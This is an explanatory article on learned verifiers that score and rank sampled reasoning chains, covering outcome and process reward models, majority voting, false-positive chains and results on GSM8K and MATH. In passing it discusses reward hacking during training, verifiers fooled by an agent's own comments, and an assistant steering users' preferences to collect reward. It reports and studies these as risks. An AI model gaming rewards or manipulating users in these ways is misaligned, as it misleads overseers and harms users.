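# Learned Verifiers for Ranking Sampled Reasoning Chains

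## Sampling many reasoning chains and choosing one

A learned verifier is a model trained to score the correctness of a language model's written reasoning. With repeated sampling, the language model answers one question many times, the verifier scores each attempt, and a program returns the highest-scoring one. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used this method on grade-school arithmetic in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Most of the evidence since then also comes from mathematics, because a program can check a final mathematical answer against a key.

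The generator is the language model that writes the attempts. Each attempt is a reasoning chain, the written sequence of steps from the question to a final answer. A step's prefix is the question and all the steps before it. Many of the works discussed below use "discriminator" or "reward model" to mean a verifier.

### Why one question yields different chains

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the program always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same question gives the same chain every time. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the chains differ, and a different word early on can change all the reasoning that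 follows.

A setting called temperature controls how much the sampled chains differ. The program divides the model's raw score $z_i$ for each token by the temperature $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities, so $p_i \propto \exp(z_i/T)$. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Cobbe and colleagues used temperature 0 for a single answer and 0.7 for a hundred.

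A language model can assign high probability to a wrong reasoning step. In *GRACE*, Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA-13B a school word problem with the correct first steps of a solution, and ranked possible next steps by their average token probability. The top candidates were all wrong, and the correct step had a much lower probability. The researchers suggest this happens because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word, which does not directly encourage valid reasoning. Further training on reference solutions can also make the generator give low probability to correct solutions that differ from the ones it saw.

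LLaMA-13B is weak by current standards, and developers now commonly train generators with reinforcement learning that rewards a chain only for reaching the correct final answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained this way still often write invalid proofs.

The probability of a whole chain is also a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains per question from Google's PaLM-540B and took a vote over their answers. Counting every chain equally gave 74.4% accuracy on GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of grade-school math problems. Weighting each vote by the chain's probability, adjusted for length, gave 74.1%. The adjusted probabilities were nearly the same for right and wrong chains. Wang and colleagues remark that this explains why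 other researchers had trained separate models to rank chains.

Sampling several chains also protects against a single error ruining the answer. Cobbe and colleagues observed that once a solution went wrong, it soon became unrecoverable because the generator had no way to correct its own errors. This is less true of newer reasoning models. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) quotes the developers of DeepSeek-R1 on how that model came to revisit and re-evaluate earlier steps during its training.

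### Four chains for one problem

Consider a small problem. A shop has 3 boxes of 8 pencils. It sells half of its pencils and then receives 4 more. How many pencils does it have? The answer is 16. Suppose that a generator produces these four chains:

| Chain | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 8 = 24 pencils at the start | The shop sells half, so 24 ÷ 2 = 12 remain | 12 + 4 = 16 | 16 |
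| B | Selling half leaves 8 ÷ 2 = 4 pencils for each box | 3 × 4 = 12 remain | 12 + 4 = 16 | 16 |
| C | 3 × 8 = 24 pencils at the start | Before the sale the shop has 24 + 4 = 28 | It sells half, so 28 ÷ 2 = 14 remain | 14 |
| D | 3 × 8 = 24 pencils at the start | Half of the pencils is 8, so 24 − 8 = 16 remain | The shop has 16 pencils | 16 |

Chains A and B are both correct but use different steps. Chain C puts the delivery before the sale. Chain D miscalculates half of 24 and then omits the delivery, but the two errors happen to cancel, so its final answer is correct.

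Majority voting, which Wang and colleagues call self-consistency, uses no verifier at all. It extracts the final answer $a^k$ from each of the $N$ chains and returns the most frequent one, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes it:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a^k = a)$$

Here 16 gets three votes and 14 gets one, so the method returns 16. It relies on correct chains reaching the same answer while mistaken chains reach different ones. The vote determines the answer but not which chain to show. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) chose at random among the chains with the winning answer. With these four chains, that rule would show the faulty chain D one time in three.

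Voting also fails when the generator's most common answer is wrong. If three of the four chains had put the delivery before the sale, the vote would have selected 14, and drawing more chains from the same generator would only have reinforced that result. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) analyses this failure and finds that extra samples can lower accuracy. A good verifier could still pick the one correct chain, because its score does not depend on how many other chains agree.

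An outcome reward model (ORM) is a verifier trained on one label per chain, which records whether the chain reached the right final answer. In use, it has no answer key and must estimate from the text alone how likely the chain is to be right. An ORM that reproduced its training labels perfectly would give high scores to A, B and D and a low score to C. The three high scores would tie, so best-of-N, which samples N chains and keeps the one with the highest score, could return D.

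Chain D is a false positive because checking its final answer marks it as correct. Real ORMs are sometimes better than their training labels at distinguishing such chains from sound ones. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that their ORM's scores agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels used to train it. They caution that this may be specific to their dataset of simple problems.

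A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Uesato and colleagues trained theirs on chains in which people had marked the first major mistake, and every step from there on counted as incorrect. An ideal PRM would therefore rate every step of A and B as correct, but only the first step of C and of D. To rank whole chains, the step scores must be combined into one number. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) multiply the probabilities that the steps are correct, so one step with a very low score gives the whole chain a low score. A and B would rank highest, and best-of-N would return one of them.

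Picking D is fine for someone who wants only the number 16, but not for a pupil who reads the solution to learn from it. Uesato and colleagues therefore measured trace error, which is the share, among chains with a correct final answer, that contain at least one major reasoning mistake. They point out that a program can easily filter out chains with wrong answers, while faulty chains with right answers are much harder to catch. A proof may have no final answer to compare, so only the steps can be judged.

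The potential gain from better selection can be large. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports results from sampling 10,000 chains per problem with the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems. For 98.44% of the problems, at least one chain had the correct answer, but the best of the selection methods tested, which included voting and reward models, returned a correct answer for only 41.41%.

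### Three uses of a score

Choosing among finished chains is the simplest use of a verifier's score and the main subject here. It leaves the generator unchanged. The verifier scores each chain after the generator has completed it, so the chosen chain can be no better than the best one in the set.

A program can also consult a verifier while the chain is still under construction. Khalifa and colleagues sample a handful of candidates for the next step $s$, given the question $q$ and the earlier steps $r$, and score each one as

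$$(1-\beta)\,\log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(s \mid q, r) + \beta\, D(q, r, s)$$

where $p_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the generator's own probability, $D$ is the verifier's score and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The program appends the winning step and repeats until an answer appears. With the generator FLAN-T5-Large on GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 26.9% under greedy decoding to 34.3%. Setting $\beta$ to zero, which leaves only the generator's probabilities, gave 27.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from the verifier. Majority voting over 40 chains reached 33.3%.

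Steering does not always help. When Uesato and colleagues picked the best candidate after every step, final-answer errors were 1 to 2% higher than when they ranked complete solutions. Part of the difficulty is that the steps in an unfinished chain may all be correct without leading toward a solution. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) argues that typical reward models can overlook this, and that a score for steering should reflect how likely the unfinished chain is to reach a correct answer.

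The remaining use is to train the generator. In one procedure that Uesato and colleagues tested, the generator writes 96 chains for each problem, an ORM selects the best, and the generator trains on the selected chains. They started with a generator that was given worked solutions only as a few examples in its prompt. Its trace error was 12.4% after training on chains with correct final answers and 5.5% after training on chains the ORM selected. Developers can also use a verifier to filter chains for a training set they prepare in advance, which *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats as a separate application.

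A verifier's mistakes matter more in training than in selection. During selection the generator is fixed, so it may produce a chain that the verifier overrates, but only by chance. During training the generator learns to produce whatever scores well, including chains the verifier overrates, so its scores can rise without any gain in correctness, a problem called reward hacking. Liu and colleagues conclude from existing comparisons that PRMs often beat ORMs at selecting chains for multi-step problems, but that their advantage is much less clear in reinforcement learning, where noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking. A verifier's good results in either selection or training are therefore weak evidence that it will do well in the other.

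### When a learned verifier is needed

An exact checker is a program that decides correctness by fixed rules rather than by training. It might compare an integer with an answer key or run code against a set of tests. The most demanding form is a proof assistant such as Lean, in which proofs are written as computer code and the software checks that every inference follows. An exact checker is a better choice than a learned verifier when it can answer the question.

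The large mathematical results of 2026 show how far formal checking can go. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in some 88 hours, and writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's model Claude, as about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean community certified the next day that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. No one had read through the argument, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A learned verifier could not have given comparable assurance about a text of that length.

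Even so, a Lean check is reliable only if it is set up correctly. Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed about such claims: whether the theorem as written in Lean means the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematics, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that theorem, and whether the proof depends on a bug in Lean's core. The check also covers only what someone has written in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code. The three papers since retracted over a sign error had no Lean code.

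Translating proofs into Lean used to require teams of volunteers. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI can now generate the code. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) still describes translating an ordinary proof as taking expert-level effort. That effort is likely to keep falling in mathematics, but most reasoning outside mathematics and programming has no accepted formal language to translate it into.

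Learned verifiers are useful where exact checks can't be applied. They can score informal reasoning, which is written in ordinary prose that no fixed rule can parse, and unfinished chains, which have no answer to compare and no complete program to run. They can also score chains for new questions that users ask, when nobody has the kind of answer key used to label training data and grade benchmarks.

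Shao and colleagues trained the verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 to check a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, list its faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, without a reference solution. On the hardest competition problems, the system kept a pool of candidate proofs and revised them for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed 64 separate checks by the verifier. Human experts then graded the best proofs and gave them 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

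Cobbe and colleagues justified verifiers partly by arguing that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. Shao and colleagues found that the ability to check solutions does not come automatically with the ability to solve problems. Before being trained to check proofs, models that did well on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws.

A formal checker can also help train a learned one. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use Lean to label the steps of proofs that a model has written in prose and in Lean side by side, and then train a verifier that reads only the prose. They also tested four commercial models from 2026 as verifiers, using prompts alone. These models labelled every step correctly in 72 to 80% of 200 held-out proofs. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels, because a correct step can fail in Lean for purely formal reasons.

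## Training a verifier from final answers

An answer key is the easiest source of labels for a verifier, because nobody has to read the steps. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifiers this way in 2021, and outcome reward models still use the same basic method. The 2021 models were from the GPT-3 family and far weaker than current ones, so their accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest.

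### The procedure of 2021

GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems. Each takes two to eight steps and comes with a solution that a person wrote in ordinary prose. The procedure had four stages:

1. The researchers finetuned a GPT-3 model on the written solutions for two epochs, meaning two passes through the training set. This model became the generator.
2. They sampled 100 chains from the generator for each training problem and labelled each chain by its final answer, which gave roughly 750,000 labelled chains.
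3. They trained the verifier on these chains for a single epoch.
4. For each test problem, they sampled 100 new chains and chose one by best-of-N.

The generator could call a calculator by writing an expression in a special format, which prevented many arithmetic errors. A generator with 6 billion parameters (6B) solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its steps, but only 5.2% when trained to give the answer directly.

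The researchers stopped at two epochs because longer training made the generator's samples too similar. When they trained a 6B generator for 100 epochs, the accuracy of its single most probable answer kept rising for most of that time, but the share of problems for which at least one of 100 sampled chains was correct peaked within the first few epochs and then fell. After seeing the same solutions repeatedly, the model became overconfident and put most of its probability on a few continuations. This is harmless when only one answer is needed, but for a verifier there are fewer contrasts between right and wrong chains during training and fewer distinct candidates to choose from afterwards.

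### The loss for one labelled chain

Let $x$ be a question together with a chain, and let $y$ be 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. The verifier, with parameters $\theta$, computes a score $r_\theta(x)$ between 0 and 1. The binary cross-entropy loss, which Liu and colleagues describe as the common choice for labels of this kind, is

$$\ell(x, y) = -\big[\,y \log r_\theta(x) + (1-y)\log(1 - r_\theta(x))\,\big]$$

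Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each chain. If the chain's label is 1, the loss is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 2.30 for a score of 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss over all labelled chains.

Cobbe and colleagues used the squared error $(r_\theta(x) - y)^2$ and found that using cross-entropy instead made a negligible difference. If a verifier cannot distinguish the chains in a group, and a share $q$ of them have the label 1, both losses are lowest when it gives every chain in the group the score $q$. The score therefore estimates the probability that the final answer is right. Both losses are pointwise, meaning that they compare each chain's score only with that chain's own label.

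### Three design choices

The researchers' default verifier scores a chain after every token rather than once at the end, using the chain's single label as the target at every position. Halfway through a chain, the score estimates how likely the generator is to reach the right answer from there. This is a harder task, because the first half of a chain often leaves the outcome open, and the token-level verifier learned more slowly. It still overtook the single-score verifier, which soon began to overfit. The researchers suggest that scoring every token pushes the model to judge the reasoning throughout, whereas a single score lets it memorise the correct final answer.

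A further experiment supports the idea that overfitting was the main difference. With dropout, which randomly switched off 20% of the network's internal signals during training to discourage memorisation, the single-score verifier performed about as well as the token-level one. Lightman and colleagues trained an ORM by a similar method in 2023 and ranked chains by its prediction at the last token.

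The researchers also kept training the verifier to predict text. The verifier is a language model whose correctness score is the raw score of one reserved vocabulary token, shifted and scaled by two learned numbers. This leaves the rest of the vocabulary free for ordinary prediction. The researchers mixed scoring and text prediction in equal parts and added the two losses. This verifier did better than one trained only to score. Starting from the finetuned generator also worked slightly better than starting from the original GPT-3 model. The researchers explain both results by suggesting that a model familiar with the language of the solutions should be better at telling good ones from bad.

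The third choice was how large to make each model. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and verification remained effective even when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. Cobbe and colleagues infer that verifiers may often use "relatively coarse heuristics" to distinguish between a generator's solutions, rather than checking them thoroughly. The evidence for this is indirect. A larger generator writes more correct chains, which would help any verifier, and a small verifier might also succeed because checking is easier than solving. The experiment does show that a verifier can rank solutions well without being able to produce them, so a good ranking does not prove that the verifier followed the argument.

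### Results

With the full training set, the 6B generator and verifier together slightly outperformed a finetuned 175B model that gave a single answer, a gain comparable to making the model 30 times larger. However, if computation grows in proportion to parameters, generating and scoring 100 chains with 6B models takes roughly seven times as much computation as generating one chain with the 175B model. OpenAI's announcement of the work reported that a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a test from the dataset, while the company's system scored 55% on the same problems.

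With few training problems, verification did no better than finetuning alone. The 175B verifiers needed fewer problems than the 6B ones to outperform finetuning. OpenAI attributes the lack of benefit on small training sets to memorisation. All the correct chains for a training problem end in the same number, so a verifier that memorises these numbers can label the chains without using the reasoning steps, but this doesn't help it on new problems. A larger set of problems makes memorisation harder and general signs of correct reasoning more useful.

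The 6B system's accuracy rose as the number of candidate chains per problem increased to 400, then declined. The researchers attributed the decline to the growing risk of finding incorrect chains that the verifier scores highly. They used 100 candidates in most experiments because that captured most of the gain. Choosing the answer by a vote among several high-scoring chains improved accuracy further. A vote among the top three to five worked best with 100 candidates, and among about the top 30 with 3,200.

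### Right answers from faulty reasoning

The central weakness of these labels is that chains like D in the pencil problem, whose two errors cancel, also get the label 1. Training therefore pushes the verifier to score D as high as the sound chain A, and a token-level verifier has a target of 1 even at the incorrect words "half of the pencils is 8".

What the verifier learns from this depends on how similar chains turn out. Suppose that 20 of the generator's 100 chains make the same mistake in computing half of 24. If 18 of them then add the delivery, they end at 20 and get the label 0, while the other two forget it and get the label 1. The best score just after the mistake is then 2/20, or 0.1, and the verifier learns that the mistake is a bad sign despite the two false labels. If 15 of the 20 forget the delivery instead, the best score is 0.75, and the verifier learns to score chains highly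 despite the mistake. An ORM learns which kinds of text go with right answers, which amounts to learning sound reasoning only where unsound reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer.

In simple arithmetic, faulty reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, which may be why Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions matched human judgements more closely than its training labels did. Similarly, in one of five hand-picked examples from Cobbe and colleagues, the verifier gave a low score to a chain that had the right answer but a faulty explanation. In another, it gave a high score to a chain that subtracted 400 from the price of the wrong piece of jewellery.

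An experiment by Lightman and colleagues indicates how much harm the false labels do. They took chains from a small generator and labelled each whole chain in two ways, once by checking its final answer and once with a large verifier trained on human judgements of steps. Verifiers trained on the second set of labels were noticeably better at best-of-N selection. The researchers attribute this to better labels for chains that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning, though they caution that such chains may matter more in the MATH dataset than in other domains. They graded the selected chains only by final answer, so the false labels did harm even when only the final answer mattered.

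Estimates of how common these chains are depend on what counts as a fault. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 15.3% of the chains in ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with human-labeled steps, contain an incorrect step but still end correctly. Some of these chains recover from the error, so labeling them "correct" is defensible.

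Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check chains with correct final answers for missing steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. The readers could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer. They found more faulty chains on harder problem sets. Selecting from more candidates with an outcome reward model raised accuracy, but a gap remained between the accuracy a program measured and the accuracy people confirmed. One problem set came from the AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would seldom succeed. One of the AIME chains gave the right answer with no intermediate calculation.

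### Answers that are easy to guess

False labels are more common when a question has few possible answers. Suppose the pencil problem asked instead whether the shop has more than 15 pencils at the end. The right answer is yes. A chain that forgets the sale gets 28, and a chain that takes half of 24 to be 8 and then adds the delivery gets 20, so both answer yes. Both match the yes-or-no key, though a numerical key would have exposed their errors.

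The size of the effect follows from two quantities. Let $p$ be the share of sampled chains with sound reasoning, and $g$ the probability that an unsound chain reaches the right answer anyway. If sound chains always answer correctly, the share of "correct" labels that belong to unsound chains is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,g}{p + (1-p)\,g}$$

| Chance that an unsound chain is right ($g$) | False share when 80% of chains are sound | False share when 20% of chains are sound |
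|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, as for a blind guess at a whole number from 1 to 100 | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| 1 in 10, as with ten options | 2.4% | 28.6% |
| 1 in 4, as with four options | 5.9% | 50% |
| 1 in 2, as with yes or no | 11.1% | 66.7% |

Hard questions suffer most, because few of the sampled chains are sound to begin with.

Real guesses are rarely blind. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, model the chance that flawed reasoning picks the right one of $n$ options as

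$$g = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing and $s$ is the model's tendency to prefer the right option despite its flawed reasoning. Wrong options that are obviously wrong raise $s$, because a model can eliminate them without solving the problem. The researchers trained generators by reinforcement learning on two-option questions, with a reward for choosing the right option. On questions with ten options, the model Qwen2-7B then scored 39.9% if the wrong option in training had been the weakest available, and 47.0% if it had been the strongest. They trained no verifier, but their reward is the same signal as an outcome label.

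Random and systematic luck affect a verifier differently. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines a false-positive rate $\rho^+$, the chance that a bad response passes, and a false-negative rate $\rho^-$, the chance that a good one fails. It notes that a right answer reached by flawed steps belongs to the first kind of error if the aim is valid reasoning. If both rates are the same for all chains, a chain that is sound with probability $q$ has the expected label

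$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,q$$

As long as the two rates add up to less than 1, this still rises with $q$. Random luck therefore narrows the gap between good and bad chains without changing their order, and enough training data can make up for it. But systematic luck can change the order. For example, if chains that eliminate options by superficial clues succeed more often than chains that attempt a derivation, the verifier learns to prefer elimination.

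False negatives often have a simple cause, such as a difference in notation. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers in mathematics and engineering, gives the example of a rule-based checker that rejects "4pi" because the key has "4π".

Developers can reduce the problem by choosing their questions carefully. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes filtering more than a million mathematics and science tasks for reinforcement learning. The company removed yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions, and questions with only a few possible answers, such as finding the rank of a matrix. It also removed questions whose answers were unusually common across the collection, such as 0, 1 and π. The company was concerned that a generator would learn to guess answers instead of deriving them. The same filters would give an ORM cleaner labels and keep it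 from learning that chains ending in 0 or 1 tend to be right.

### Outcome-trained verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Lee and colleagues trained several kinds of verifier under the same conditions and found that ORMs matched step-trained verifiers across 14 subject areas but fell behind them in mathematics, where the smaller ORM did worse than majority voting. The questions in the 14 areas had ten options each, and the test checked only whether the selected chain ended with the right one. The result is good evidence that ORMs can select correct answers in these subjects, but it cannot show that the reasoning in the selected chains is sound.

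The same study tested whether ORMs only recognise answers. The researchers took chains with a wrong step and a right answer, and replaced every step except the last with steps from other chains. The ORMs' performance dropped significantly, and more for the 7B verifiers than for the 1.5B ones. ORMs evidently use the intermediate text, but it is less clear whether they check it, since steps from another chain may not fit the problem and a coarse heuristic could detect that.

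The coverage of the training data matters, as it did in 2021. Lee and colleagues found that ORMs trained on a single subject did much worse than those trained on all 14 subjects. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that many reward models lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes, especially models that output only a score.

When an AI agent works on a software fault, the record of its thoughts and actions serves as the reasoning chain, and tests serve as the answer key. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes labelling each record by whether the agent's final code passes the task's tests. An earlier project, *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), used an ORM to choose among an agent's attempts. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.6% with one attempt to 29.8% with eight and 32.0% with sixteen.

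Training on such labels corrects a strong bias toward approval. *SWE-Critix* (2026) reports that an untrained Qwen3 model approved almost all of the more than 43,000 records it judged, including nearly all of the failures. Finetuning largely fixed this but left the model too strict, and it recognised only 67% of the successful attempts. Reinforcement learning raised that figure to 85% with little loss in the model's ability to catch failures.

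Verifiers have also relied on coarse heuristics in this setting. *R2E-Gym* (2025) found that verifiers that read an agent's record without running its code depended heavily on the agent's stated thoughts, more than on the final code change. In one case from the mathematics library SymPy, the verifier approved a failed attempt while its attention was concentrated on passages such as the agent's comments about its work.

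## Training a verifier from human judgements of each step

A person who reads a chain can mark the step where it goes wrong, even if the final answer is right. Researchers call this feedback process supervision, and feedback on final answers alone outcome supervision. Reading steps takes far more work than consulting an answer key, so it matters whether the resulting verifiers are better, and why.

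### A comparison on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison in 2022, using GSM8K and a language model with 70 billion parameters. They varied the supervision of both the generator and the verifier. One generator trained on GSM8K's human-written solutions, which counts as process supervision because the model learns to imitate every step. Another started with only five worked examples, then trained on its own chains that reached the right answer. The verifier was either an ORM or a PRM.

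To label steps for the PRM, annotators compared each chain with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the generator would have to undo to reach the correct solution. After removing unreliable annotations, the researchers had 1,560 chains with 9,856 step labels. They trained the ORM on 96 automatically labelled chains for each of about 7,100 problems. Because the step-labelled set was small, they started the PRM from the trained ORM, so the PRM had also learned from final answers.

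| Generator learned from | Selection method | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own chains with right answers | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human-written solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Its own chains with right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |

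The low end of each range counts a mistake only if both annotators marked it, and the high end counts it if either did.

Process and outcome supervision gave similar final-answer accuracy for both generators and verifiers. Trace error differed more, mainly because of how the generator was supervised. With a generator trained on human-written solutions, replacing the ORM with the PRM lowered trace error by only 0.9 points, or about two of the 200 chains that annotators checked for each system. This difference is much smaller than the disagreement between annotators.

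The ORM probably did so well because its predictions matched the human step labels surprisingly often, 85% of the time, compared with only 77% for the final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer internally.

Some trace errors are mistakes in wording. In one chain the researchers picked as a bad example, every calculation is right, but a man "goes out 6 face masks every day".

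### The PRM800K dataset

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4), the harder MATH problems and far more human labels. Labellers marked each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, such as a valid step that was a poor suggestion). The labelling instructions differed slightly from these definitions. Under them, a correct, easily checked step was positive if it also made progress towards the solution and neutral if it did not. When scoring chains, the researchers counted neutral steps as positive, so a valid step that makes no progress does not lower a chain's score.

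Labellers saw the correct final answer but not a reference solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards one method. Before starting the main phase, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 trial questions. The training set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Those problems include 4,500 from the MATH test set, which left 500 test problems for evaluation.

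In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step. For chain C in the pencil problem, which puts the delivery before the sale, a labeller would mark step 1 as positive and step 2 as negative, and not judge step 3. This rule makes the two kinds of supervision easier to compare, because they give the same information about a correct chain, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake in an incorrect one. The rule also limits the extra work of labelling steps, because a labeller without an answer key would have to find a mistake anyway to reject the chain.

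The researchers ranked the generator's solutions with their best PRM so far and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers, which they called "convincing wrong answers". They did not choose solutions at random because many random solutions contain obvious errors, which a good verifier already catches. If the answer key is right, the PRM must have overrated at least one step in each convincing wrong answer, so labelling that step corrects a known mistake. The researchers retrained the PRM between ten rounds of collection. Selecting solutions this way left the dataset with far more wrong solutions than right ones.

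### Results on MATH and on unseen tests

Lightman and colleagues chose among 1,860 candidates per problem on MATH, and chose among 100 per problem on exams published after the model's pretraining data was compiled. These were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American pupils take for university credit, and the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions.

| Test | Problems | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
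|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All unseen tests | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM did best on every test, and on MATH its lead grew with the number of candidates. The ORM beat voting overall on the unseen tests only because of the AMC problems, and it did worse than voting on all three AP exams. These exams are small, with one AP Calculus question worth 2.2 points, but the PRM's advantage is consistent.

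Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from Uesato and colleagues' 2022 result to the amount of step supervision. Their own data suggest that a little process supervision gives similar accuracy to a lot of outcome supervision, consistent with the earlier result. With more step labels, process supervision gives higher accuracy.

### Separating detailed labels from accurate ones

The MATH result alone cannot show that more detailed labels made the PRM better, because the two verifiers trained on different chains. The PRM's training set was mostly convincing wrong answers, while the ORM's was about ten times larger and sampled at random. The ORM's labels also included false positives, so the PRM's labels were more accurate as well as more detailed.

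The relabelling experiment mentioned in the previous section, with the finished PRM as the labeller, separates these effects. The researchers took smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less computation, and sampled up to 200 chains per problem. They then trained three verifiers on the same chains with different labels. The sound chain A and the faulty chain D from the pencil problem, which both end in 16, show the difference. If the large PRM judges both correctly, the labels are:

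| Small verifier | Source of labels | Labels for A | Labels for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | Answer key | 1 | 1 |
| ORM | Large PRM | 1 | 0 |
| PRM | Large PRM | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The large PRM rejected a step if it gave the step more than a 20% probability of being negative. The threshold was this low because the model tended to rate steps too favorably.

The two ORMs differ only in the accuracy of their labels, so the gap between them measures the benefit of removing false positives, apart from any mistakes the large PRM made. That benefit was noticeable, but the small PRM clearly outperformed the ORM with cleaned labels at every training set size. Removing false positives therefore explains only part of the small PRM's gain, and the rest comes from knowing where the first mistake is. Lightman and colleagues published these results only as curves, so the size of each part can't be determined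 exactly. They consider the ORM with cleaned labels the more relevant baseline because false positives may be less common outside MATH.

They attribute the remaining gain to credit assignment, the problem of working out which step made a chain fail. Most chains for a hard problem are wrong, so the label "wrong" conveys little information. If nine in ten chains are wrong, the label carries $\log_2(1/0.9) \approx 0.15$ bits. If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, its location carries another $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits.

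Detailed labels help only if they are accurate, which may partly explain why the PRMs that Lee and colleagues trained lost their lead over ORMs in the test on 14 subject areas. Humans had labelled the mathematical steps in PRM800K, but a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, labelled the steps for the 14 areas. When Lee and colleagues simulated errors in the mathematical step labels, the PRM was particularly sensitive to them.

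### The value of convincing wrong answers

Lightman and colleagues also used the small-scale setting to measure the gain from choosing which solutions to label. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more per problem. They filled 80% of each new training set with the highest-scoring solutions that had wrong answers, and 20% with the highest-scoring solutions among the rest, right or wrong. They compared how fast accuracy rose with the number of labelled solutions, and estimated that selecting solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as selecting them at random.

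The gain was smaller for the largest training set, which used 200 of the 1,000 solutions. The researchers suggest that using so many left too little room for selection. They also tried retraining the small PRM during collection, as they had when collecting the human labels. This was unstable and gave no improvement, so there is no direct evidence that the retraining helped PRM800K. The 2.6-fold figure depends on labels from a model, and no one repeated the experiment with human labellers.

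### The alignment argument

Lightman and colleagues also argue that process supervision is safer. A model rewarded for outcomes may learn to achieve good outcomes through bad behaviour. Process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, which should also make the reasoning easier to read. Safety methods often reduce performance, an effect known as an alignment tax. The researchers say process supervision has a negative alignment tax because it also gave better results.

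Uesato and colleagues make a related argument about tampering, where a system corrupts the feedback it receives. An assistant rewarded for satisfied users might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, a later change in a user's preferences earns the assistant no extra reward. This removes the incentive to steer users, but the assistant could still influence them by accident.

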